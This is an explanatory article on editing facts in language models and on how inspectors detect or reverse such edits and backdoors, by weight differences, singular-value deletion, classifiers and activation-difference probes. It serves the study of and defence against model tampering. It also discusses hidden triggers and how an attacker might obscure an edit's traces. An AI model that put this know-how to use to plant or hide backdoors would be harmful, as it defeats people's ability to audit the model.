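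When Fang and colleagues calculated the projector P from only 10% of the usual sample, locality on Llama 3 fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. This drop is hard to reconcile with P having almost no effect, because a poorer estimate of P should then do little harm. Neither paper explains the discrepancy.

Protecting earlier edits may account for much of AlphaEdit's advantage. Liu and colleagues added the same protection to MEMIT and made 5,000 edits to Llama 3, one at a time. MEMIT's success rate was 87%, while AlphaEdit's had fallen to zero. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit did better, with a success rate of 96% compared with 75% for MEMIT.

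Liu and colleagues' editor, BetaEdit, restores the penalty for disturbing ordinary keys and periodically recalculates the projector to include earlier edits. After 10,000 single edits to Llama 3, 73% of BetaEdit's edits still worked, compared with 0% for every other editor in the comparison. But the model's most likely output was correct on only 10% of neighbour prompts, down from 22% before editing.

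### The original results and a reproduction

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment with the released code. The table shows the percentage of neighbour prompts on which each model still gave the original object a higher probability than the edit's new one.

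| Model | No edit | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.5 | 49.4 | 51.6 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| GPT-J | 83.1 | 52.1 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 75.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.5 | 52.7 | 60.5 | 66.4 | 66.1 |

Choosing between the two objects at random would score 50%. AlphaEdit avoided 43% of MEMIT's loss on Llama 3, 61% on GPT-J and 33% on GPT-2 XL, and the reproduction confirms AlphaEdit's scores. Fang and colleagues also present a proof that the model's output on preserved knowledge stays the same, but Llama 3 still lost more than 21 points with AlphaEdit. The proof requires an exact null space and covers only the sampled keys.

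AlphaEdit seems to be worst at preserving other facts about the edited subject. Yang and colleagues tested it on Olmo 3 7B and measured locality of 72.8% on CounterFact but only 33.4% on RippleEdits, whose locality questions mostly concern the edited subject. They give no score for the unedited model, so the size of the loss is unclear. A low score is still expected, because a projector can't separate two facts that have the same key.

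Fang and colleagues also reported that Llama 3 kept its scores on six general language tests through 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan found the same, then continued to 10,000. Their locality scores on CounterFact were:

| Model | No edit | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.5 | 69.0 | 49.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT-J | 83.4 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 62.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.1 | 66.1 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
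| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.1 | 66.5 | 46.7 | 44.9 |

At 5,000 edits, efficacy had also dropped to about 49% on all four models. GPT-J's efficacy then rose to 98% at 10,000 edits, which would be strange if the model had really collapsed at 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation.

The decline in Llama 3's general abilities is easier to interpret. The model's F1 score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. A model that always chose the same option would score 0.1 if each of the four options were correct equally often. Llama 3's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

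These results look better than those of Jung and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.1 lost most of its TriviaQA score after 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit. Batching may explain part of the difference. Making 2,000 edits in batches of 100 changes the weights only 20 times, and each change is computed for 100 facts together.

Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models often wrote incoherent text, even though their efficacy, generalization and locality matched the published figures. Comparisons between two objects can't detect this problem. A fault in the released text-generation code caused part of it. Replacing that code fixed the unedited models' output but not the edited models', and the cause of the remaining incoherence is unknown.

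AlphaEdit also failed on some newer models. Gemma 2 2B learned fewer than half of the edits and lost 31 points of locality, while Qwen2.5 3B learned nearly all of them and lost only 4 points. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that a normalisation step after Gemma's MLP rescales the edit, which AlphaEdit's formula doesn't account for.

### Keeping new facts in a separate store

Storing edits separately avoids this kind of interference because the original matrix stays the same. GRACE keeps a list of keys and values for one layer. If the hidden state is close enough to a stored key, GRACE uses the stored value, and otherwise the model runs as before. WISE keeps edits in a second memory and routes each input either there or to the original weights. Both methods still need a rule for which questions an edit covers, and errors in that rule can change an unrelated answer or leave the old answer in place.

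GRACE mostly makes the second mistake. In Fang and colleagues' test on Llama 3, it answered 93.6% of the edited zsRE questions correctly but only 1.0% of their rewordings, while AlphaEdit scored 94.5% and 91.1%. In Jung and colleagues' CounterFact test, GRACE had perfect locality, but an editor that rarely changes the model's answers will naturally have high locality, and only 6.5% of GRACE's edits worked even with the original wording. WISE did poorly on both efficacy and locality in Yang and colleagues' test on Llama 3, scoring 43.6% and 61.6% after 1,000 edits.

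Jung and colleagues measured how much locality depends on the routing. Their method, LightEdit, stores new facts as text and retrieves the five that best match a question. A second model, the selector, filters these for relevance before LightEdit adds them to the prompt. On zsRE, removing the selector lowered locality from 99.7% to 46.1%, although the language model's weights were the same in both cases.

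Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, build the routing into the model itself. ALOE leaves the matrix W unchanged and gives each edit i an address vector a_i and a write vector u_i. For an incoming key k, the layer returns

Wk + Σ g_i u_i

where g_i = φ( α_i (a_i · k/‖k‖ − τ_i) )

The gate g_i compares the key's direction with the address. The function φ rises smoothly towards 1 above the threshold τ_i, and α_i sets how steeply. Well below the threshold, φ is exactly zero. A key that overlaps with the edited key by 5% receives 5% of the edit in ROME, but would normally receive none of it in ALOE.

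Li and colleagues train the addresses to respond to rewordings of the edited question but not to unrelated questions or other questions about the same subject. They compared ALOE with five other editors on three datasets, CounterFact, zsRE and KnowEdit, making 839 to 1,301 edits per dataset. The table gives each editor's range of scores across the datasets, and ALOE's range also covers all three models.

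| Editor and model | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Qwen3 8B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.57–0.90 | at most 0.20 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98–1.00 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.33–0.58 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 7B | 0.82–0.98 | 0.13–0.89 | 0.84–1.00 |
| ALOE, all three models | 0.955–0.999 | 0.217–0.472 | 0.981–1.000 |

These results come from ALOE's own paper, and only ALOE was given examples of questions whose answers each edit should not change. The paper's locality score requires the edited model to generate exactly the same answer as before, which is much stricter than requiring it to rate one object as more likely than another. This helps explain why AlphaEdit scores lower here than in its original paper.

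ALOE has near-perfect locality, but it gives the new answer to fewer than half of the reworded questions. In a sample of 256 edits, the gates opened to 0.86 on average for the original wording and to 0.057 for rewordings. ROME and AlphaEdit do better on rewordings because their key hardly depends on anything in the question except the subject, but this also makes them disturb other facts about that subject. ALOE's address also includes the relation, which protects those facts but makes the edit sensitive to wording.

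The trade-off between locality and generalization is more severe on some models than on others. On Llama 2, AlphaEdit had a locality of 1.00 on both zsRE and KnowEdit, with generalization of 0.89 and 0.80. Li and colleagues don't explain why AlphaEdit did so much worse on Llama 3.1.

### Do entailed changes survive?

AlphaEdit had better locality than MEMIT without making fewer of the changes that an edit entails, though both methods made few of these changes on MQuAKE, whose questions require combining a new fact with others. Fang and colleagues found that on GPT-J, AlphaEdit scored 5.0% and MEMIT 3.4%. When the models reasoned step by step, the scores rose to 9.1% and 6.1%. On a set of recent facts from Wikipedia, AlphaEdit also beat MEMIT both on related questions whose answers should change (57.3% to 42.7%) and on locality (54.8% to 41.0%). By the time of these tests, MEMIT had done more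 general damage to the models, which may explain part of AlphaEdit's lead.

A gate is more likely to block entailed changes. If ALOE edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the question "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" has the same subject as the edit but a different relation. ALOE's training treats such questions as ones the edit should not affect, so a well-trained gate would stay closed and the model would still answer France. Li and colleagues give no scores for entailed changes. LightEdit avoids this conflict by putting the new fact in the prompt, where the model can reason from it, but its selector must first identify the fact about the city as relevant to a question about the country.

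## Can an edit be found by examining the weights?

An inspector who has a trusted copy of the original model can always find an edit, and can often work out which subject it concerns. Without a trusted copy, an inspector can often still find and undo a ROME edit, because the edit is unusually large compared with the rest of the matrix. The techniques for doing this work poorly on AlphaEdit edits.

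Nearly all of these techniques look for direct footprints (marks in the changed matrix itself), not spillover. An edit with an interference coefficient of zero for every other key would have no spillover, but the edited matrix would still differ from the original in the same recognisable way.

### Comparing with a reference model

The simplest check uses a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if any part of the file changes. If a downloaded model's checksum differs from the one its developer published, the file is not the one the developer released. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that this check is only as reliable as the source of the checksum. Someone who uploads an altered model can publish a matching checksum beside it, so the inspector needs one that the original developer has authenticated, for example with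 a digital signature. Even then, a match doesn't show that the released model was harmless. A mismatch doesn't show what changed, and it can result from saving the same weights in another number format.

With a reference model, the inspector can subtract the original weights from the suspect ones. The result is zero everywhere except in the matrices that someone changed, which means one matrix for ROME and usually five or six for MEMIT. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to change far more. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama 3.2 3B with the original:

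| Version | Matrices changed | Share of parameters in those matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit to MLP weights | 3 | 2.35% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 196 | 87.7% |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data | 196 | 87.7% |

The number of changed matrices distinguishes the direct edit from the harmful and harmless fine-tuning, but it can't tell those two apart. Tanveer's automatic rule flagged all three. It looks for rows that changed much more than the others and for differences concentrated in a few directions.

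In another of Tanveer's examples, a change was easy to see in the weights but almost invisible in the model's behaviour. The model was a version of Phi-2 with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. About 0.0002% of its parameters differed from the original model's. On eight ordinary prompts, its most likely next token matched the original's at every position, and the average KL divergence was 0.000015. Yet one row of the weight difference was 226 standard deviations above the average row.

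That figure mostly reflects how few rows changed, not how much they changed. Phi-2's embedding matrix has 51,200 rows, and if exactly one of them changes, by any amount, the formula gives √51,199, or 226.27, which is the value Tanveer reports. An inspector with a reference model doesn't need this statistic to detect a change, since any nonzero difference is enough. It is more useful for deciding where to look first in a model that has many legitimate changes.

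An inspector who has the original weights could use them and discard the suspect copy. Comparing the two is worthwhile when the inspector wants to know what someone changed, for example to check whether an announced correction includes other changes.

### Reading the subject from the difference

The ROME formula makes it possible to identify the edited subject from the difference alone. Every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same vector, (C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ, where k_e is the edited subject's key and C is the covariance of ordinary keys. Multiplying by C cancels the C⁻¹:

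ΔW C = δ k_eᵀ / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e)

Each row is now a multiple of the key itself. In the two-neuron layer used earlier, C had 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and one of the keys was (10, 1). An edit at that key gives a difference whose rows are multiples of (0.1, 1), where the second neuron has the larger entry. Multiplying by C turns (0.1, 1) back into (10, 1).

Sun and colleagues, in their work on reverse-engineering edits, extend this to many facts at once. With the edited keys in K and their gaps in R, as before, the MEMIT formula becomes

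ΔW C = R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ Kᵀ

Every row of ΔWC is a weighted sum of the edited keys. The inspector doesn't know R, so they can't recover each key separately, but they can recover the space the keys span exactly. The rank of ΔW also equals the number of edited facts, provided that no key is a combination of the other keys and no gap is a combination of the other gaps. In practice, rounding in the stored weights adds a little noise in every direction, so the inspector has to count only the directions in which the change is clearly larger than the noise.

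To turn this space into names, Sun and colleagues start from a list of candidates. They put each name into a generic sentence, such as "The mother tongue of … is", run it through the reference model and record the key k at the lowest edited layer. This works because a subject's key hardly depends on the sentence around it. Each name then gets a score:

score = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the recovered space. The score is 1 if the candidate's key lies entirely inside the space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. For a single ROME edit, the score is the absolute value of the cosine between the candidate's key and the edited one. If the rank shows that there were 100 edits, the inspector picks the 100 names with the highest scores.

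For 100 CounterFact facts edited by MEMIT, this method searched a list of 2,000 candidates and found 99% of the subjects in Llama 3 8B Instruct, 95% in GPT-J and 94% in Qwen2.5 7B. It also found the subject of every ROME edit, but the test covered only five edits for each model and dataset. Comparing only the two models' outputs found 68% of the MEMIT subjects in Llama 3.

The method also works when the inspector has less information or the model has been edited repeatedly. Extending the list to 10 million names from the film database IMDb lowered the success rate for Llama 3 only from 99% to 96%. Estimating C from 100 samples of text worked about as well as the usual 100,000. After ten successive batches of 100 edits, the method still found at least 95% of the subjects in all three models.

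The method needs a small change for AlphaEdit, whose formula has the projector P where MEMIT's has C⁻¹. The rows of ΔW then lie in the span of the projected keys, so the inspector projects each candidate's key with P before scoring it. P removes part of each key, but the method still found 99% of the subjects in Llama 3.

To find which fact about a known subject had changed, Sun and colleagues put the subject into 1,000 sentence templates and looked for the one where the edited model's answer was much more certain than the original model's. For Llama 3, the correct template ranked first for 51% of edits and in the top 20 for 94%. Although this step uses the models' outputs, it still searches for a direct footprint, because it looks for the response to the edited question and not for changes in other facts.

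Sun and colleagues present this as an attack on privacy. A company might edit a model to remove someone's phone number and then release the new version, and anyone with both versions could work out whose number it was. They note that an auditor could use the same calculation to check what an update really changed. But the calculation can identify the subject only if the right name is on the list of candidates, and an editor can obscure the fingerprint, so failing to find a subject does not show that nobody edited the model.

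*Imprint Reader* (2026) tries to avoid the need for a list. It trains a language model to describe in ordinary words what a weight update taught. The model is asked only to summarise the change, without being told the subject or the question. The method needs the update itself, so it also requires a reference model.

### Finding an edit without a reference model

An inspector who has only the suspect model can't calculate ΔW, but a large edit may still stand out within the edited matrix. A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms in order of size:

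W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The singular values σ are the sizes of the terms. A ROME edit adds a single rank-one term to the original matrix. If this term is much larger than any in the original matrix, it appears almost unchanged as the first term of the edited matrix's sum. If it is of similar size to the top terms, it mixes with several of them, and if it is much smaller, it disappears among thousands of others.

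In their work on tracing and reversing edits, Youssef and colleagues measured this by comparing the row directions of the update with those of each term. In GPT-2 XL, the first term matched the update almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In GPT-J, the similarity was 0.77 for the first term and 0.45 for the second. In Llama 3 8B, it was only 0.20 for the first term and somewhat higher for the next three, so the edit was spread over several terms.

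This suggests that an inspector could undo an edit simply by deleting the top k terms, without knowing anything about the edited fact. Youssef and colleagues tried this on 310 single ROME edits per model, with k up to 15. The first three columns of figures show how often it restored the next token the model gave before the edit.

| Model | k = 1 (%) | k = 5 (%) | Best k (%) | Still gives the edited answer at k = 15 (%) |
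|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 77.4 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 66.8 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 24.5 |

In one example, an edit had made GPT-2 XL place the headquarters of the Hellenic Army in Glasgow, and after the deletion the model answered "Athens, Greece" again. Qwen2.5 sometimes kept the edited answer, for instance that Nissan created the BMW 5 Series. An inspector wouldn't know the best k in advance, but this matters little because the scores hardly change when k is close to its best value.

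The original answers can come back because ROME adds a term to the matrix without erasing what was there. Deleting exactly that term would restore the original matrix, but deleting the top terms also removes parts of it, which may be why the method removes the edited answer more often than it restores the old one. The deletions don't seem to do much general harm, since Llama 3 performed about as well on six general tests with 15 terms deleted as it had with the edit in place.

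Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found another mark that ROME and MEMIT edits share. They trained a single binary mask, a fixed pattern that switches off some of the edited weights. It reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and over 70% of new ones, so edits to different facts seem to depend on many of the same weights. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits suppress the old knowledge without overwriting it, which fits the results from deleting the top terms.

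A model may also contain edits that the inspector wants to keep, such as honest corrections, and deleting the top terms removes those too. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shrinks only chosen entries within the top terms, but the inspector first has to know which facts to reverse. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, deleting the top terms preserved the model's answers for only 21% of the edits meant to stay, compared with 74% for the selective method and 85% for a baseline that edited the model again. Jiang and colleagues conclude that their method can separate individual edits when there aren't too many of them.

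### Detecting that an edit exists

An inspector who can reverse an edit still needs to know whether there was one. Youssef and colleagues tested whether deleting a matrix's top terms affects the model's output differently when the matrix has been edited. They had the model continue each of 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens with the top k terms deleted, for every k from 0 to 15, and counted the distinct continuations. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 per passage with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. Llama 3 produced 1.84 and 1.36.

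These are averages, and Youssef and colleagues don't propose a threshold or report how often one would be wrong. An inspector would also need to know what is normal for the model, which is hard to establish without an unedited copy.

This test may also depend partly on spillover. If the first term were exactly the edit, and the edit had no effect on the Wikipedia passages, deleting that term would leave the continuations unchanged, and an edited matrix would produce no more variety than an unedited one. The extra variety therefore means either that the edit was already changing the model's output on unrelated text, or that the top terms mix the edit with parts of the original matrix. The published averages aren't enough to tell which.

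A second test by Youssef and colleagues uses only the weights. The rows of a ROME update all lie along one direction, and in the GPT models more than 80% of them point the same way. Adding the update therefore makes the rows of the edited matrix more alike. Their average cosine similarity rose by more than 175 times its original value for one relation in GPT-2 XL, and by more than 25 times for one in GPT-J. An inspector can then spot the edited matrix by comparing it with those in the model's other layers. The test fails on Llama 3, where about half of the update's rows point each way and their effects cancel.

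Smaller edits are harder to find by any of these methods. To reverse single AlphaEdit edits, Youssef and colleagues had to delete 475 of the 1,600 terms in each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL, and 2,162 of 4,096, more than half, in Llama 3. This restored 81% of the original answers in GPT-2 XL and 64% in Llama 3. They checked general abilities with only 15 terms deleted, so they did not measure the damage done by these larger deletions.

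Youssef and colleagues attribute the difference to AlphaEdit's projector. AlphaEdit's penalty on the size of the update may explain it better, at least for Llama 3, where the *FisherEdit* results described earlier show that the projector does very little at its usual setting. A smaller update has a smaller singular value, so it would rank lower in the list whatever its direction.

Results for MEMIT fall between those for ROME and AlphaEdit. Deleting up to 60 terms from each edited matrix restored at most 75% of the original answers in Mistral 7B and 55% in Qwen2.5. After a batch edit of 1,000 facts, the best results fell to 67% and 47%, and required deleting hundreds of terms or more.

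### EditScope and the need for training edits

Youssef and colleagues also developed EditScope, which is meant to identify the new object, such as "Rome", from an edited matrix. The model always receives the same five invented tokens, which carry no information. The researchers inserted 600 edited matrices one after another and trained the other weights in the same layer until the model output the object that each edit had introduced. They then tested the trained model on edited matrices not used in training.

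For ROME edits, EditScope identified the right object 99% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 98% in GPT-J, 96% in Llama 3 and 91% in Qwen2.5. On relations that were absent from the training edits, accuracy was between 87% and nearly 100%. For MEMIT edits, accuracy was 91% in Qwen2.5 and 66% in Mistral. For AlphaEdit, it was below 3%, probably because the new object is less dominant in the edited matrix.

A simpler classifier predicted which relation an edit had changed, such as a person's native language. With 30 relations to choose from, it was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for the baseline.

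EditScope still partly depends on a reference model, because all of its training edits started from the same unedited matrix, which an inspector with only the suspect model wouldn't have. The inspector could make practice edits to the suspect matrix instead, but each of these would also contain the suspected edit, and the experiments don't cover that case. EditScope also assumes that the matrix has been edited and always produces an answer, so it can help explain an edit already detected but can't show that one exists.

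### Scanners and language models as inspectors

Two studies from November 2026 tested more general forms of inspection, mostly on backdoors and other harmful behaviour rather than edits to single facts. Tanveer's scanner can work without a reference model. It tries rare tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations and examines the model's output, then assigns one of three verdicts. The table shows the results for 22 models.

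| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered models (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean models (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner labeled four of the five altered models "backdoored" and none of the clean ones. It labeled the fifth altered model and all the clean models "suspicious", so that label barely helps to tell them apart. Tanveer had also adjusted the scanner's rules using some of the same models, so its accuracy on new ones is unknown.

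The scanner's strongest verdict also depends on the model's outputs rather than its weights, because the model must write something like a request to run a program or download a file. A false statement about the Eiffel Tower would not qualify, however clearly the edit showed in the weights. Tanveer's tests included a GPT-2 model with a ROME-style edit. The difference between its weights and the original's was almost entirely rank one and easy to see, but the scanner rated the model only as suspicious.

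The second study, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, read weights as text. Astra could open weight files but not run code. In one test, it received a small base model and two adapters, which are sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. One adapter gave the base model a harmless personality, and the other made it lie or run a scam. Astra picked the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases.

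Random guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time if the 32 cases were independent. But they involved only four adapters, two harmless and two malicious, so a single accidental difference between them could account for many of the correct answers. Astra never worked out what the malicious adapters did. When the malicious adapter contained a backdoor, Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, which is no better than chance.

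Astra also compared pairs of small language models, one of which had learned to write gibberish in response to a trigger. It identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the model had been poisoned throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when it had been poisoned during a little extra training at the end. Random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. Goworek and colleagues think the first pair was easier because its models had been trained separately and differed much more. The second pair is more like an edited model and its original, although an edit's changes are concentrated in a few matrices, while the extra training spread its changes over all the weights.

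Even in the ten successful runs, Astra mistook some rarely used tokens for the trigger because they had trained embeddings in only one of the models. The tokens had probably come from the gibberish. Similarly, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a language model asked what data a network was trained on may give a plausible answer from its own knowledge of public datasets, so a correct guess doesn't by itself show that it inferred the answer from the weights.

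## Can an edit be found from the model's behaviour, and is spillover what gives it away?

An inspector can often find an edit by questioning the model, but the methods tested on localized edits all require asking about the edited fact itself. ROME makes a model unusually confident in its new answer, and a classifier can learn to recognise this. That confidence is a direct effect of the edit and would be there even if nothing else had changed. Nobody seems to have built a detector of localized edits that relies on spillover. In the existing experiments, spillover mostly makes detection harder, because it makes unedited facts look edited.

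### Questioning the suspected fact

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) set out the basic task in *Has this Fact been Edited?* and call it DEED (detecting knowledge edits). Given an edited model and a prompt about one fact, a detector has to decide whether the answer comes from the model's original training or from a later edit. It can use the last layer's hidden state at the prompt's final token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities.

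Youssef and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, making 1,000 edits from zsRE and 1,000 from CounterFact with each. Like MEND, MALMEN uses a second neural network to produce its updates. The researchers made each ROME and MEND edit separately on the original model, and made the MEMIT and MALMEN edits all at once. They kept only the edits that also worked on a reworded prompt. They also used the reworded prompts for detection, because an inspector wouldn't know the attacker's wording.

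The classifier combines many small decision trees and was trained on just 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The table shows its F1 scores in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that were flagged).

| Editor | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
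| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| None | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

For the last row, the classifier received the same two groups of facts from the unedited model and did no better than guessing, so the facts themselves don't explain the other scores.

The main sign of an edit is overconfidence. In the unedited GPT-J, the highest next-token probabilities were almost the same for both groups of facts. ROME and MEND raised them most for the edited facts, and MALMEN hardly raised them at all. ROME has a large effect because it adjusts the new value to make the new object as probable as possible, without stopping at an ordinary level of confidence. Holmov and colleagues found that the mask they use to reverse ROME and MEMIT edits works by removing excess attention in later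 layers, which also suggests that the edited value has too strong an effect.

An inspector may not need access to the hidden states. For ROME edits, the probabilities alone worked nearly as well as the probabilities and hidden states together. The ten highest probabilities, which some hosted models return, usually worked almost as well as the top 1,000.

Models can be overconfident about unedited facts too. The unedited GPT-J answered only about a quarter of zsRE's locality questions correctly, so it was probably unsure about most of the unedited facts, which made a confident answer stand out. A newer model is confident about many more true facts, which could make edited facts harder to pick out. The detector also did worse when each edited fact was paired with an unedited one with the same object, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" and "Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin". For MEMIT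 edits to GPT-J, F1 fell from 88.7% to 71.3% on zsRE and from 77.9% to 72.8% on CounterFact.

### More spillover, harder detection

In the DEED results, editors that cause more spillover tend to be harder to detect, which is the opposite of what we would expect if spillover gave edits away. The next table lists each editor's detection F1 score on CounterFact and the change it caused in locality, in percentage points from the unedited model.

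| Editor | GPT-J: locality change | GPT-J: F1 | GPT-2 XL: locality change | GPT-2 XL: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −1.6 | 90.7 | +0.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | −2.2 | 77.9 | +0.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | −10.6 | 59.4 | −9.3 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | −14.8 | 62.0 | −8.3 | 67.7 |

Four editors are too few to establish a general rule, and MEND's low F1 scores partly reflect how the classifier combined its two kinds of input. Using only the probabilities, the classifier reached an F1 of 76.5% for MEND on GPT-J, about the same as for MEMIT. Its recall was 96.1%, but its precision was only 63.5%. Since the test contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, the classifier must have wrongly flagged about 55% of the unedited ones, probably because MEND's edits spilled over and raised the model's confidence in facts they were not supposed to change.

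Li, Song and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*. Their classifiers sort a model's answers into six categories: unedited, honest factual update, and four kinds of harmful edit. With more information about the output probabilities, a classifier missed fewer edits, 12.7 on average instead of 33.6, but wrongly flagged more of the roughly 80 unedited items, 30.6 instead of 23.6. Li and colleagues suggest that the edits had changed the model's answers to these items too.

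A false alarm about one fact could still be a correct sign that someone has edited the model. For that to work, the detector would have to raise no alarms on unedited models. Li and colleagues' classifiers did much worse on unedited models, with a high error rate, and Youssef and colleagues left to future work the question of whether a model contains any edits at all.

### Editors the detector has not seen

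An inspector usually has no list of known edits to train a detector on, but can make practice edits to the public model that the suspect one was built from and train on those. This works well if the inspector knows the editing method. Youssef and colleagues trained classifiers on edited copies of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, then tested them on edited copies of instruction-tuned versions of those models. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL on zsRE, F1 was 95.0%, compared with 96.6% when they trained and tested on the same model.

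They also trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the other. F1 was between 82.7% and 90.8% for ROME, and between 70.4% and 76.8% for MEMIT. For MALMEN, classifiers trained on zsRE scored only 25.9% on CounterFact with GPT-J and 6.8% with GPT-2 XL. In all of these tests, the same editor made both the training and test edits.

The evidence on unfamiliar editing methods is mixed. Mao, Lin and colleagues (May 2026) report in *EditRisk-Bench* that classifiers of this kind detect ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL with high accuracy but do not generalise well to methods they were not trained on, though the paper discusses transfer only briefly. Li and colleagues report a more favourable result. They trained classifiers on edits made by one of three methods and tested them on edits made by another. In 111 of 144 comparisons, the classifier kept more than 60% of its usual score.

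Keeping 60% of a score is an easy standard to meet, and Li and colleagues' classifiers may have recognised the topics of the questions instead of the edits. Most of the edited questions came from different datasets than the unedited ones, and the categories differ in subject matter. One editor, UnKE, put the new answer into GPT-2 XL for only 1.4% of the facts, no better than no edit, yet the best classifier still scored 0.81. Li and colleagues conclude that failed edits leave traces too. Topic recognition is at least as plausible, because it would carry over to any editor and would explain why the classifiers made so many errors on unedited models.

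Some detectors don't need examples from a particular editor. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, September 2026) reports detecting altered facts without a reference model at an average F1 of 84.2%. It also reports that making edits more robust widened their effect on neighbouring facts. An attacker who tries to hide an edit's direct traces may therefore cause more spillover. MALMEN's edits likewise combine little overconfidence with a large loss of locality. If spillover is ever useful for detection, it will probably be for edits like these.

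### Reading what a model has learned from unrelated text

The nearest thing to a spillover detector comes from research on fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that training on a narrow topic changes a model's hidden states even on text that has nothing to do with the topic. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

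1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text. Record the hidden states in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample.
2. Subtract the original model's hidden state, h, from the fine-tuned model's, h′. Average the difference over all the samples, separately for each of the five positions j: d_j = average of (h′_j − h_j).
3. Translate d_j into words. One way is to insert a scaled copy of it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever the inserted vector represents, and list the tokens the model then considers most likely.
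4. Add a scaled copy of d_j to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it answers 20 unrelated requests, and see what the answers have in common.

In one example, researchers had trained a model only on number sequences chosen to give it a preference for cats. The average difference translated into tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues added it to the hidden states, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with an answer about "cat coffee".

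They applied the method to 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers had trained 20 of the 33 on invented documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice, six on a word-guessing game, and one on the number sequences. GPT-5, acting as an investigator, then received the results and tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. It could also send a limited number of messages to the original and fine-tuned models. A second language model graded the investigator's answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the investigator had found the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details. The comparison investigator received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests instead of the activation differences.

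| Investigator | Messages allowed | Grade of at least 2 (%) | Grade of at least 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Chat only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues explain these traces as a form of overfitting. If every training sample concerns baking, a model can reduce its error by always favouring baking-related text. To test this, they replaced the part of the hidden state along d_j with its value from the original model. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. In those two, at least, the traces came from a change that harmed predictions on ordinary text, so they are a kind of spillover.

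The method always needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, but the base model from before chat training worked about as well as the version from just before the suspected change.

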